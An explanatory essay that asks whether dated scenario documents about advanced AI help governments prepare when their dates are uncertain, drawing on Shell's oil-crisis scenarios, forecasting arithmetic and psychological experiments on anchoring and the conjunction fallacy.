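# Do Scenario Documents About Advanced AI Help Governments Prepare When Their Dates Are Uncertain?

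## Forecasts, scenarios and preparation plans

Governments planning for advanced AI can draw on forecasts, scenarios and preparation plans. Researchers publish forecasts of when AI will do most cognitive work at least as well as people, a point usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scenarios such as *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describe the arrival of AGI as a story, often with dates. Institutes run exercises and draft plans for what officials should do if such systems appear. Supporters of the scenarios and plans argue that they prepare policymakers even if the dates prove wrong. Critics answer that a detailed story focuses readers on one year and one course of events, and makes them overconfident.

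A scenario document can help a government prepare even if its dates are wrong. For example, a research group might warn a health ministry in 2024 that AI systems will break into hospital networks without human help by 2026, and that nobody in the country could restore those networks within a week. If the ministry responds by hiring and training a recovery team, and the attacks start in 2029, the team will be ready even though the forecast was three years off. A rival group might correctly predict 2029, but its report wouldn't help if every official in the ministry read it and no office changed its budget.

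### What the words mean

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, that can later be checked against events. A *scenario* is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, list its usual components: the state of the world in some final year, an interpretation of how present events will develop, and a causal explanation of how the present leads to that final state. A *preparation document* sets out what to build, decide or rehearse before an event whose timing is unknown.

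Real documents often mix forecasts, scenarios and preparation plans. Someone who writes a scenario and gives it a 20 percent chance has also made a forecast, which readers can fairly score. Plans often open with a scenario because it is hard to rehearse without a specific situation. A forecast should be judged by its accuracy, but a plan should be judged by whether its preparations work when they are needed. If a flood comes ten years later than expected, the flood plan still succeeds if the pumps work.

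In AI forecasting, a *timeline* is an estimate of when a given capability will arrive, and the date depends heavily on which capability is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the question without changing the definition could shift answers by another 10 to 15 years.

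A good timeline is a spread of probability over years, and a spread has more than one candidate for "the" year. Take an invented forecaster at the start of 2026:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
| 2028 | 11% | 31% |
| 2029 | 9% | 40% |
| 2030 | 7% | 47% |
| 2031 | 5% | 52% |
| Later, or never | 48% | – |

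Her *modal year*, the most likely one, is 2027. Her *median year*, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2031. The median is later because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive a very long time from now, so the probability is concentrated in the early years and then trails off.

A forecaster might set a scenario in 2027 while giving AGI only a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. A reader who takes 2027 as the year she expects AGI has misread her, since she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it won't have arrived by then. If it hasn't, her credibility should fall only modestly. A sceptic who gave AGI a 2 percent chance of arriving by then would have put 98 percent on that outcome, so an observer comparing the two should multiply the odds in her favour by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Had she put 90 percent on arrival by the end of 2027, the factor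 would be about 0.1, and the observer could reasonably stop relying on her forecasts.

Her median also moves. Once 2026 and 2027 have passed, 80 points of probability remain, and the years 2028 to 2031 hold only 32 of them, so her new median lies beyond 2031. To outsiders this looks like a retreat from her earlier forecast, although she has learned nothing except that two years went by.

A three-year shift in a forecast matters a good deal to a state that needs three years to train inspectors or build a secure data centre. Sarma and colleagues therefore seem hasty in thinking that a move from 2027 to 2030 has little operational consequence. They concede in the same review that, on the shortest credible timelines, many preparations would not be ready in time.

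### From nuclear war to the oil market

In the United States, scenario planning grew out of attempts to think through how a nuclear war might go. Herman Kahn made his name doing this at RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, which he joined in 1947. As Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts, military experience counted for little in this work because nobody had fought such a war. Kahn instead wrote out hypothetical sequences of events, and in 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute to continue the work. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes a parallel origin in France, led by Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. The French were more concerned with which future ought to happen than the Americans, who came to attach probabilities to their outcomes.

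Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell asked only that a scenario be plausible. In 1965 Shell had introduced a computerised system for planning six years ahead, on the assumption that the world would stay much as it was. A small team under Ted Newland and Pierre Wack developed scenarios as an alternative. Wack was an economist who had come across Herman Kahn's approach while working for Shell's French company.

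Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how the team considered what each oil producer would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, so it would be better off leaving oil in the ground than putting money in the bank. Iran was going to run down its reserves and would come to prefer higher prices to higher volumes. The team concluded that no producer had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the proceeds. Meanwhile, the import needs of the United States, Western Europe and Japan were about to grow faster than ever.

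In September 1972 Shell's planning team presented top management with six scenarios in two families. The A family dated a supply disruption to 1975, when an agreement on oil prices came up for renegotiation. The B family described worlds in which enough oil kept flowing, and the planners wrote it largely so that managers would find it unbelievable. One B scenario, the "three miracles", required huge discoveries in every oil province at once, though Shell's explorers gave each province only a 30 percent chance. It also required producers to empty their reserves to suit their customers, and it required that no war, natural disaster or surge in demand occur once all spare capacity had gone. Managers who had assumed business as usual could now see that their assumption depended on conditions like these.

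The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, after the oil embargo and well before the date in the A family. By then the team had already changed how it handled dates, and its new method is still a good one for events whose timing is unknown. In the 1973 round, the planners treated the disruption as certain and its timing as unknown. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios, one in which it came five years late, roughly the time needed to bring an oil facility into service, and one in which it came 15 years late, roughly the time needed to pay one off. They used these to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. They also simulated the shock before, during and after an ordinary business downturn, which led them to prepare for a much deeper slump than they would otherwise have expected.

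Shell (2013), in its own history of the practice, credits the 1973 scenarios with gains of billions of dollars from selling refineries and installations or deciding not to replace them. Wack reports that the company, already less centralised than its rivals, passed more decisions to its national businesses so that each could respond to the shock as it experienced it. But he also reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Shell also briefed the governments of the main consuming countries, including on the likely effects on inflation and the balance of payments, and the planners afterwards expected those governments to react only after the shock had happened.

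Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who did the work or from the company that paid for it, so it is weak even if their accounts are honest. Wack writes that the October events convinced any managers who still had doubts, so nobody can separate the scenarios' effect from that of the embargo, which every other oil company also lived through. Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation but still had "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than its competitors. Failures also get retold less often. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the operation came close to closure at least three times.

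MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives anecdotes from other firms. UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001, influenced by one of its scenarios, and a credit union survived the collapse of Enron, its only corporate sponsor, because its managers had earlier considered a future without Enron. The same article says there is almost no empirical evidence on how scenario planning affects executives' judgment, and that the few experiments contradict each other. If a hundred firms each imagine four futures, at least one firm will have imagined the crisis that occurs, and articles will be written about that firm.

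Another risk of forgiving wrong dates is that forecasters who were simply wrong can claim to have been early, unless they recorded beforehand what they expected and why. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied about 28,000 political and economic predictions by some 280 experts. As Wright and Goodwin relate, the experts usually did no better than simple statistical models, and they were skilled at explaining away their misses, often by saying that only the timing was off. Wack's team can make that excuse more credibly than most because it recorded in advance which countries would restrict supply and why, although the restriction came with an embargo rather than the price talks the team had in mind.

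### The case for and the case against

Wack argues that managers make decisions using a mental model built from experience. When the world no longer fits that model, better figures do not help, because the model also determines which figures seem relevant. A good scenario makes the model's assumptions explicit so that colleagues can debate them. Wilkinson and Kupers add that a scenario is a story rather than a position, so people can discuss an unpleasant possibility without taking sides or first settling whether their boss believes in it. This may appeal in government, where civil servants sometimes avoid speculative risks. Scenarios also let people rehearse. When the oil crisis of October 1973 hit, Shell's managing directors had already talked through something comparable.

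Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, applies this argument to AI on the grounds that the alternatives perform poorly. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters have no similar past events from which to estimate a base rate. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did only narrowly better than chance, although another analysis of AI questions on the site found better results. In a separate tournament, domain experts and people with strong forecasting records debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, and their views did not converge. This is *deep uncertainty*, a situation in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. The group therefore recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures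 to find those that work in all of them. If none does, it recommends using forecasting to decide which futures deserve weight.

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, because it is plausible and would be terrible. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to approach AGI forecasts the same way, treating specific years as tentative and building capacity for a range of cases, including inconvenient ones, since tools made for a hard case often work in an easier one. If that is right, a wrong date does little harm. The comparison is imperfect because military planners know roughly what an invasion looks like, whereas nobody has seen AGI, so a ministry could rehearse diligently for the wrong thing.

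The most careful critics of scenario planning, Wright and Goodwin, want to repair it, which gives their criticism more weight. Each added detail makes a story less probable, so any fully detailed scenario has, in their word, an "infinitesimal" likelihood of coming true. Even a chain of ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the steps before it, has only about an 11 percent chance of happening in full. Yet people who imagine a chain of causes tend to judge it more likely than the probabilities of the separate steps allow, and building scenarios may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Psychologists have tested this directly, and their results need separate discussion.

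Besides false confidence, scenarios can cause *anchoring*, in which a number or story people have already seen influences their later estimates. Wilkinson and Kupers, writing with inside knowledge of Shell, say that people are tempted to cling to scenarios once they become familiar, and that when Shell offered three, managers were drawn to the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the company normally offered two. These managers were senior executives whose own planners repeatedly told them that scenarios were not predictions. A legislator who has only one story, with a year in its title, has much less protection against anchoring.

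Scenario exercises also leave out many possible futures. In the common form of the method, participants pick two large uncertainties and combine their outcomes to get four stories. Wright and Goodwin point out that a different pair might have produced quite different stories. Convergence Analysis describes a study of AI futures by Kyle Kilian and colleagues that used 14 factors with 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The researchers reduced these to four by using expert forecasts to find clusters. Many of the discarded combinations surely make no sense, but the four that remain are very unlikely to include every important surprise.

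Dated scenarios can damage the credibility of officials who rely on them. An official who defended a budget by citing 2027 will have a harder time with the next request if 2028 passes quietly. Explaining that 2027 was the forecast's single most likely year, not its median, will not persuade the finance ministry. Forecasts can also change what they describe, so a document meant to give governments time to prepare could shorten that time. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development.

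The two sides disagree less than the slogans suggest. Wright and Goodwin accept that several divergent scenarios can moderate overconfidence in any one of them, and that building scenarios with outsiders present makes an unwelcome risk harder to deny. Wack rejects scenarios that merely put numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. The remaining dispute is about how a single vivid, dated story affects readers who did not help create it, which is how a published AI scenario usually reaches a government. Shell did nearly the opposite. Its planners presented several stories at once, held long meetings and, after their early failures, studied the managers' own worries before writing. Even solid proof that scenarios worked at Shell would therefore apply only in part to published AI scenarios.

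### Four levels of benefit

Asking whether a document helped is too vague, because a document can help at four levels and each requires its own evidence. Shell's case shows how quickly that evidence becomes scarce.

| Level | What changes | What would show it | Shell, 1972–73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Decision-makers read or hear it | Briefings, readership, citations | Top managers and several governments sat through presentations |
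| Judgment | Their beliefs improve | Estimates before and after, set against people who did not read it | Planners' recollections; no measurement |
| Action | A decision or a capability changes | A dated decision, with reason to think it would not have happened anyway | At most a third of decision centres at first; later decentralisation and reported refinery sales |
| Outcome | Less harm follows | Comparison with similar bodies that did not prepare | The company's own claim of billions; no comparison |

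Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A scenario can gain attention and still worsen judgment if a gripping story leaves readers certain of the wrong year. This is the critics' point, and it is why the second level requires beliefs to improve, not merely change. Good beliefs also do not produce decisions by themselves. A strategy+business profile of Wack observes that most companies that create scenarios find it difficult to make real decisions from them. *Four decades of business scenarios* offers one explanation for the exceptions: where scenarios did influence decisions, the team that wrote the scenarios had stayed together to carry out the decisions.

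The imaginary ministry with the accurate 2029 report failed because it did not act on what it knew, and real institutions have failed in the same way. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call such cases "predictable surprises", disasters for which the people in charge had all the information they needed, and they count the attacks of 11 September 2001 among them. According to Wright and Goodwin, leaders fail to act because the cost of prevention is immediate and definite, the benefit is vague and in the future, and nobody earns credit for a disaster that did not happen. Airlines, for example, would probably not have paid to armour their cockpit doors before 2001. A better forecast would not have changed that calculation much, but making someone responsible for prevention and giving them a budget might have.

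The fourth level, avoided loss, is also the hardest to observe, because detecting a harm that preparation prevented requires a comparison with someone who did not prepare. Even the favourable business research mostly doesn't measure avoided losses. A survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which Wilkinson and Kupers cite as evidence that the practice works, found value instead in firms' improved ability to perceive, interpret and respond to change, in their improved ability to learn, and in their influence on others. Avoided losses are even harder to detect for AI documents that are only a few years old, so the most demanding question anyone can usually ask about these documents is which decision changed and whether it would have changed anyway.

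## Experiments on how scenarios change judgment

Psychologists can test a scenario's effect by giving it to one group of people, withholding it from another and comparing the two groups' estimates, which nobody could do at Shell. Few researchers have run such experiments on scenario planning as organisations practise it, and the results at first appear contradictory. Older experiments on how people handle numbers and stories explain much of the contradiction.

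### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring works even when the number is obviously meaningless. In the classic demonstration, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky rigged a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 to stop only at 10 or 65, according to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. People watched the wheel stop, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw a 10 and 45 percent among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people start from the number in front of them, adjust away from it and stop too soon.

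A year in the title of a scenario might work in the same way, and critics say that *AI 2027* anchored debate on its date. But the wheel's number was random and should have been ignored, while a date from people who have studied the question carries some information, so a reader who moves towards it may be reasoning well. To show anchoring, a researcher would have to give readers the same story with different, randomly chosen years and see whether their own estimates moved towards the year they read.

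Anchoring also distorts how people judge a chain of events. In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag, with each marble put back after it was drawn. Most preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red to betting on a single red draw from a bag that was half red, although the seven-draw bet wins only 48 percent of the time. Most also preferred the single 50 percent draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which wins 52 percent of the time. They seem to have started from the 90 or the 10 and adjusted too little. People who make this mistake will overrate a story made of likely steps, which is usually the only error that critics of scenarios mention. They will also underrate a danger that could arrive by any of several unlikely routes.

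Suppose a health ministry reads a story with five steps: a developer trains an AI system that can find and exploit software flaws, a criminal group obtains it, the group uses it to attack hospitals, the hospitals' defences fail, and staff cannot restore the network within a week. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the chance that every step so far has happened falls from 80 percent after the first step to 64, 51, 41 and finally 33 percent. A reader who found each step convincing might put the chance of the whole story nearer 80 percent than 33, which would be a large overestimate.

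Hospitals can also lose their networks in ways the story does not describe, so the ministry should plan on a figure higher than 33 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance of a week-long outage even when some step in the story does not happen, the total chance of an outage is 33 percent plus a fifth of the remaining 67, or about 46 percent. An outage is therefore nearly as likely as not, even though the story as written will probably not happen.

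### Why a detailed story seems more likely

A story's details can also make it seem more probable than one of its own parts, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85 percent of the students chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They appear to have judged how well each answer fit Linda instead of how probable it was.

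The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so the researchers had another 119 students rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale. Even then, 82 percent rated the detailed statement higher. Asking people which statement they would bet on for a chance to win ten dollars reduced the error rate to 56 percent. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error. When the sketch was removed and Linda was described only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody answered correctly, which suggests that the error depends on the added detail seeming to fit. Asking how many people out of a given number would fit each description, rather than how probable each is, also removes much of the error.

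In a scenario, the detail that makes an event seem more plausible is usually a cause of it. When the researchers asked 115 students about a randomly chosen man, 58 percent wrongly judged him more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29 percent of another group made the same error when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, so the causal link between age and heart attacks roughly doubled the error rate.

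The most relevant experiment took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. The effect was smaller for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, which was estimated at 0.22 percent alone and 0.36 percent together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

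Supporters of scenarios can interpret the Istanbul result differently. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory estimates. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a plausible route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. If so, the other group's estimate of 0.14 percent was too low because its members had not imagined how a break might happen. We cannot tell from the experiment which group was closer to the truth, because nobody can check such small probabilities against one year's events.

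Tversky and Kahneman also found that naming a cause tends to raise the judged probability of an event most when the cause is plausible but does not come to mind unaided. Much of a good scenario writer's work is finding such causes. This can make a reader's estimate more or less accurate, depending on how far she was underestimating the event beforehand, and nobody knows how far readers underestimate events involving advanced AI.

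### Experts who imagined too many futures

Philip Tetlock, who studied expert predictions, had political experts imagine many scenarios about the Japanese economy and the possible break-up of Canada. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a summary of the exercises on the economics blog Bet On It, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent beforehand, as they should when only one of the listed outcomes can happen. Afterward, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

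The experts pictured Quebec leaving and the other provinces then going their separate ways. Each sequence was so vivid that they raised its probability, but they did not lower the probabilities of the sequences they were not picturing at that moment. If an expert's probabilities totaled 158 percent, an outcome given 40 percent had a probability of only about 25 percent once the total was scaled to 100. An official who took the 40 percent at face value would have overestimated the risk by more than half.

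The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. This is partly arithmetic, since when only one outcome in a list can occur, raising the probability of every outcome mostly raises the wrong ones. Tetlock calls open-minded experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who reason from one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes normally forecast better, but in these exercises the foxes who specialised in the country concerned did worst. They could invent a convincing path to almost anything, whereas the hedgehogs dismissed the odd hypotheticals and so kept their probabilities coherent. The foxes' poor result is the more troubling part, because they are the experts a ministry would ordinarily want to consult.

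Requiring the experts to make their answers add up to 100 percent would have removed the most obvious mistake. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a scenario course that taught this rule. The course was part of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that Tetlock helped to lead, which trained its volunteers for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course also covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases. Collins counts the project's training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. Because the scenario course had so many parts, its results cannot show that the scenarios themselves helped. They do suggest that a government could use scenarios to widen its list of possibilities without accepting the inflated probabilities from Tetlock's exercises.

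### Students who became less sure, and more sure

People are usually too confident in their estimates. In laboratory studies, when people gave a range they were 98 percent sure contained the true figure, the figure fell outside it about 30 percent of the time. Scenario planning might correct this by reminding people of what could go wrong. Schoemaker tested this idea in 1993 with MBA students, who chose their own strategic questions and forecast ranges for figures such as profit margin or market share. They widened their ranges after using scenarios.

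Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to offset another. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed but unlikely story feel plausible, which leads people to widen a range that overconfidence had made too narrow. This explanation also fits Tetlock's experts. But Schoemaker's experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges after any second look at the problem.

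A later experiment, by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, did have a control group and found the opposite. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) summarises it. Psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had used none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group or the students' familiarity with the subject may explain why the two experiments had different results. The MBA students knew something about the businesses they had picked, whereas few undergraduates have a settled view of murder rates fifty years ahead, so a scenario may have given them an opinion they didn't have before.

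Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, report the most favourable result for the method. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The result on framing is encouraging for officials, who often hear rival lobbies describe the same risk in opposite ways. The result on decision quality is weaker than it sounds because the students rated their own decisions, as Phadnis and colleagues point out. People who have just finished a thorough exercise may believe they decided better whether or not they did.

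### Transport planners choose more flexible options

Phadnis and colleagues looked for evidence outside the classroom, at three American transport bodies: a state department of transportation, an ocean port and a federal agency. These bodies had dozens of real investments to assess over a 30-year horizon, including highways, rail lines and ports. They invited experts from freight companies, government planning offices, the military and universities to one-day workshops. The experts knew that the three bodies would consider their answers.

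Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers assigned the experts at random to one of three or four prepared scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group read and discussed its own scenario and judged which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone watched videos of all the scenarios, heard each group explain its judgments, and looked for investments that would be useful in most futures and wasteful in none. The experts answered the original questions again after each stage.

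The full exercise changed most judgments without reliably changing overall confidence. At the port, 70 percent of 285 judgments changed, but average confidence was 81.1 percent before and 81.4 percent after. At the state agency, 55 percent of 343 judgments changed, again with no reliable shift in confidence. These results don't support claims that scenarios reduce or increase overconfidence.

People who worked with a single scenario tended to shift their judgments to fit it. After the morning session at the port, 63 percent of the changed judgments about investments that suited the group's scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. Among investments that the scenario made wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 percent overall. The evidence is somewhat circular, because the researchers used each group's own votes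 to decide which investments suited its scenario, but the effect resembles what critics fear from a published document with only one scenario. Experts who had been certain at the start changed fewer of their judgments, about 36 percent.

The study at the federal agency produced the result most useful to supporters of scenarios. In it, 27 experts chose among four strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for later use (the most flexible). They chose the least flexible strategy 65 percent of the time before the workshop and 50 percent afterwards. They chose one of the more flexible strategies 12 percent of the time before and 23 percent afterwards. This is arguably a better result than a change in confidence would have been, because people who do not know when or how a technology will arrive should often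 want to keep their options open.

The study has several weaknesses. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so there was no control group, and a day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The questionnaire indicated which strategies were more flexible. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people who had spent the day together. Unlike a minister, the experts did not have to answer for their recommendations. Flexibility is also not always right, because an office that keeps every option open may never build anything.

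### Scenarios that made decisions worse

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal used a task with a known right answer. Paul Goodwin is one of the critics who want to repair scenario planning, so he had no obvious wish to see it fail. The 68 participants were business students at Bilkent University in Turkey finishing a course in forecasting. Each saw graphs of 20 weeks of past demand for six phones and tablets. They forecast the following week's demand, estimated the chance that actual demand would fall within 5 percent of their forecast, and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the six products.

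The researchers had made up the demand figures. Each series varied randomly around an average of 125 units with no trend, so the best forecast was always 125. One group of students saw only the graphs, a second also received a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third received strongly worded ones.

Students without scenarios missed the right answer by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7. The scenarios also moved the students' production decisions further from the best available plan. They did not reduce overconfidence, which was extreme in every group. Only six of 408 estimates implied more variation in demand than there really was.

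Goodwin and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because forecasters already pay too much attention to the latest figure. When the latest week's demand was above the product's average, the students seem to have believed the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one, and they did the opposite when demand was below average. If so, scenarios meant to show both sides gave the students a reason to trust the latest random movement. Something similar could happen with AI, where a startling new system might make the fast scenario in a briefing look right, and six months with little news might make the slow one look right.

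A formula generated the demand in this experiment, and nothing in the scenarios could affect it, so a scenario could only distract. Real scenarios sometimes contain a fact or a cause that the reader had missed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that scenarios make forecasts worse in general, but much better evidence that an opposing scenario does not automatically balance the first one, even for students trained in forecasting.

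### Why the results conflict

| Study | Participants | Use of scenarios | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's exercises | Political experts | Imagined many futures | Totals and accuracy of probabilities | Both got worse |
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Applied scenarios to questions they had chosen | Width of ranges | Wider |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Received one or more | Stated confidence | Higher |
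| Meissner and Wulf | Graduate management students | Scenario planning or traditional tools | Framing bias; self-rated decisions | Less bias; better ratings |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport practitioners | Studied one, then discussed several | Confidence; choice of strategy | No overall change; more flexible choices |
| Goodwin and colleagues | Business students | Read a best and a worst case | Forecast error; production decisions | Both got worse |

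Much of the conflict arises because Schoemaker counted wider ranges as an improvement, and found them, while Tetlock measured accuracy, which fell. The same change of mind could produce both results. Someone who comes to see more outcomes as possible will widen a range, which looks like humility, but will also raise every probability on a list, so that the total exceeds 100%. A wider range is not an improvement in itself. If an official's range for the arrival of AGI was already wide enough, widening it further only makes it less useful.

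The number of scenarios also matters, but its effect is less simple than advocates suggest. A single scenario moved the transport experts towards investments that suited it. Adding a second scenario did not keep the Turkish students from being swayed by one, because they could ignore the other. In the transport workshops, the scenarios were harder to ignore because colleagues stood up and explained what each future would require. That may be why several scenarios worked better there, but nobody has tested this by running the workshop without the presentations.

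People who write a scenario examine every link in the story, but they tend to build it from what they already believe. Wright and Goodwin cite research suggesting that this can strengthen the assumptions the exercise should challenge. They also cite an observation that participants keep returning to familiar economic factors such as interest and exchange rates. People who only read a scenario may encounter causes they would never have thought of, but they have not helped test them. None of the experiments in the table compared writers and readers of the same scenarios, so they cannot show which risk is greater.

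Even a group that writes its own scenarios may refuse to act on them. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticizes the literature for consisting largely of apparent success stories and proposes careful study of the failures. Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described one failure in *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team* (2002). They led a scenario exercise with the senior managers of a company that faced a major strategic dilemma. Every alternative seemed to threaten the company's long-term future, and the managers found comparing them so stressful that they avoided the decision. The chief executive's behaviour made the avoidance worse. This is a single case reported by the people who ran the exercise, but consultants have little reason to invent a failure of their own. A cabinet that hears three frightening accounts of AI and sees no acceptable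 response to any of them could also avoid deciding.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

A dated scenario can also affect judgment after its date has passed. If officials prepare for 2027 and nothing happens, they may ignore the next warning. Nobody has measured this for AI, but tornado warnings offer a comparison. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed, controlling for other influences on casualties.

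Where the false-alarm ratio was higher, tornadoes killed and injured more people. An increase of one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. This is probably because people who have sat through many false alarms are slower to take shelter, although the study measured only casualties, not how people behaved. Previous research had found little sign of such an effect. Earlier warnings also saved lives, and the two effects were about the same size, so forecasters could not expect to reduce casualties by accepting later warnings to avoid false alarms, or more false alarms to warn earlier. Simmons and Sutter therefore did not conclude that forecasters should simply warn less often.

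The percentages do not apply to AI. Tornado warnings come from one agency, year after year, and residents find out within the hour whether each was right. Weather forecasters get the same quick feedback, which Wright and Goodwin give as a possible reason why their probabilities are so reliable. AGI would arrive only once, and people might disagree about whether it had. Warnings about it come from many groups with different definitions and track records. A legislator may still lump these groups together and refuse to listen to one because another's predicted date passed without AGI.

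The effect probably runs in the same direction for repeated dated warnings, and the consequences could be harder to reverse. A family that ignored the last siren can still run to the basement when it hears the next one, whereas a government that closed its preparedness office after a quiet year might need three years to rehire the staff. If a forecaster gave an event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027, a quiet 2027 doesn't make the forecast a false alarm, but readers will only know this if the probability was as prominent as the date.

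### From students and managers to governments

The basic errors are likely to affect officials too. The forecasters in Istanbul were professionals, and specialist knowledge made Tetlock's experts more vulnerable to them. The transport workshops come closest to government, since public agencies ran them and state and federal planners took part. They suggest that officials can use several scenarios without becoming more overconfident. But those officials understood highways and had decades of experience with ports. On AI, many officials may be more like the undergraduates who had no view of their own until they read a scenario.

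Governments also make decisions differently from individuals. A forecast passes through advisers, a finance ministry and perhaps a legislature before it affects a budget. Each may correct the previous one's error, or they may all have read the same scenario and repeat its date as if each had reached it independently. Experiments that test people one at a time cannot show which of these happens. One-day studies also do not measure how long an effect lasts.

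Some management scholars have long objected that laboratories remove the complexity that makes strategy difficult. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, take the objection seriously but still want more experiments. They count 23 ways of creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. They propose testing parts of the process separately, then testing the same idea in different settings instead of only repeating the original procedure.

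Derbyshire and colleagues also distinguish problems whose possible outcomes can all be listed from problems that remain open to surprises. The demand for phones in the Turkish experiment was the first kind, which is why the researchers could score the forecasts so exactly. Scenario planning is meant for the second kind, where the right answer may take decades to appear. Accuracy is therefore easiest to measure where scenarios are least needed, which weakens the case against them. Tetlock's exercises still support that case, because Canada's future was an open problem and the experts' accuracy still fell.

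No published experiment appears to have given policymakers an AI scenario and compared them with colleagues who did not receive one. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could assign officials to read a single story set in 2027, the same story set in 2035, several stories with different dates, or an ordinary briefing. Each official would then estimate a median year for AGI, assign probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes and divide an imaginary budget. The difference between the 2027 and 2035 groups' answers would measure anchoring directly, and probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent would reveal Tetlock's problem. Asking the same questions six months later would show whether any effects had lasted.

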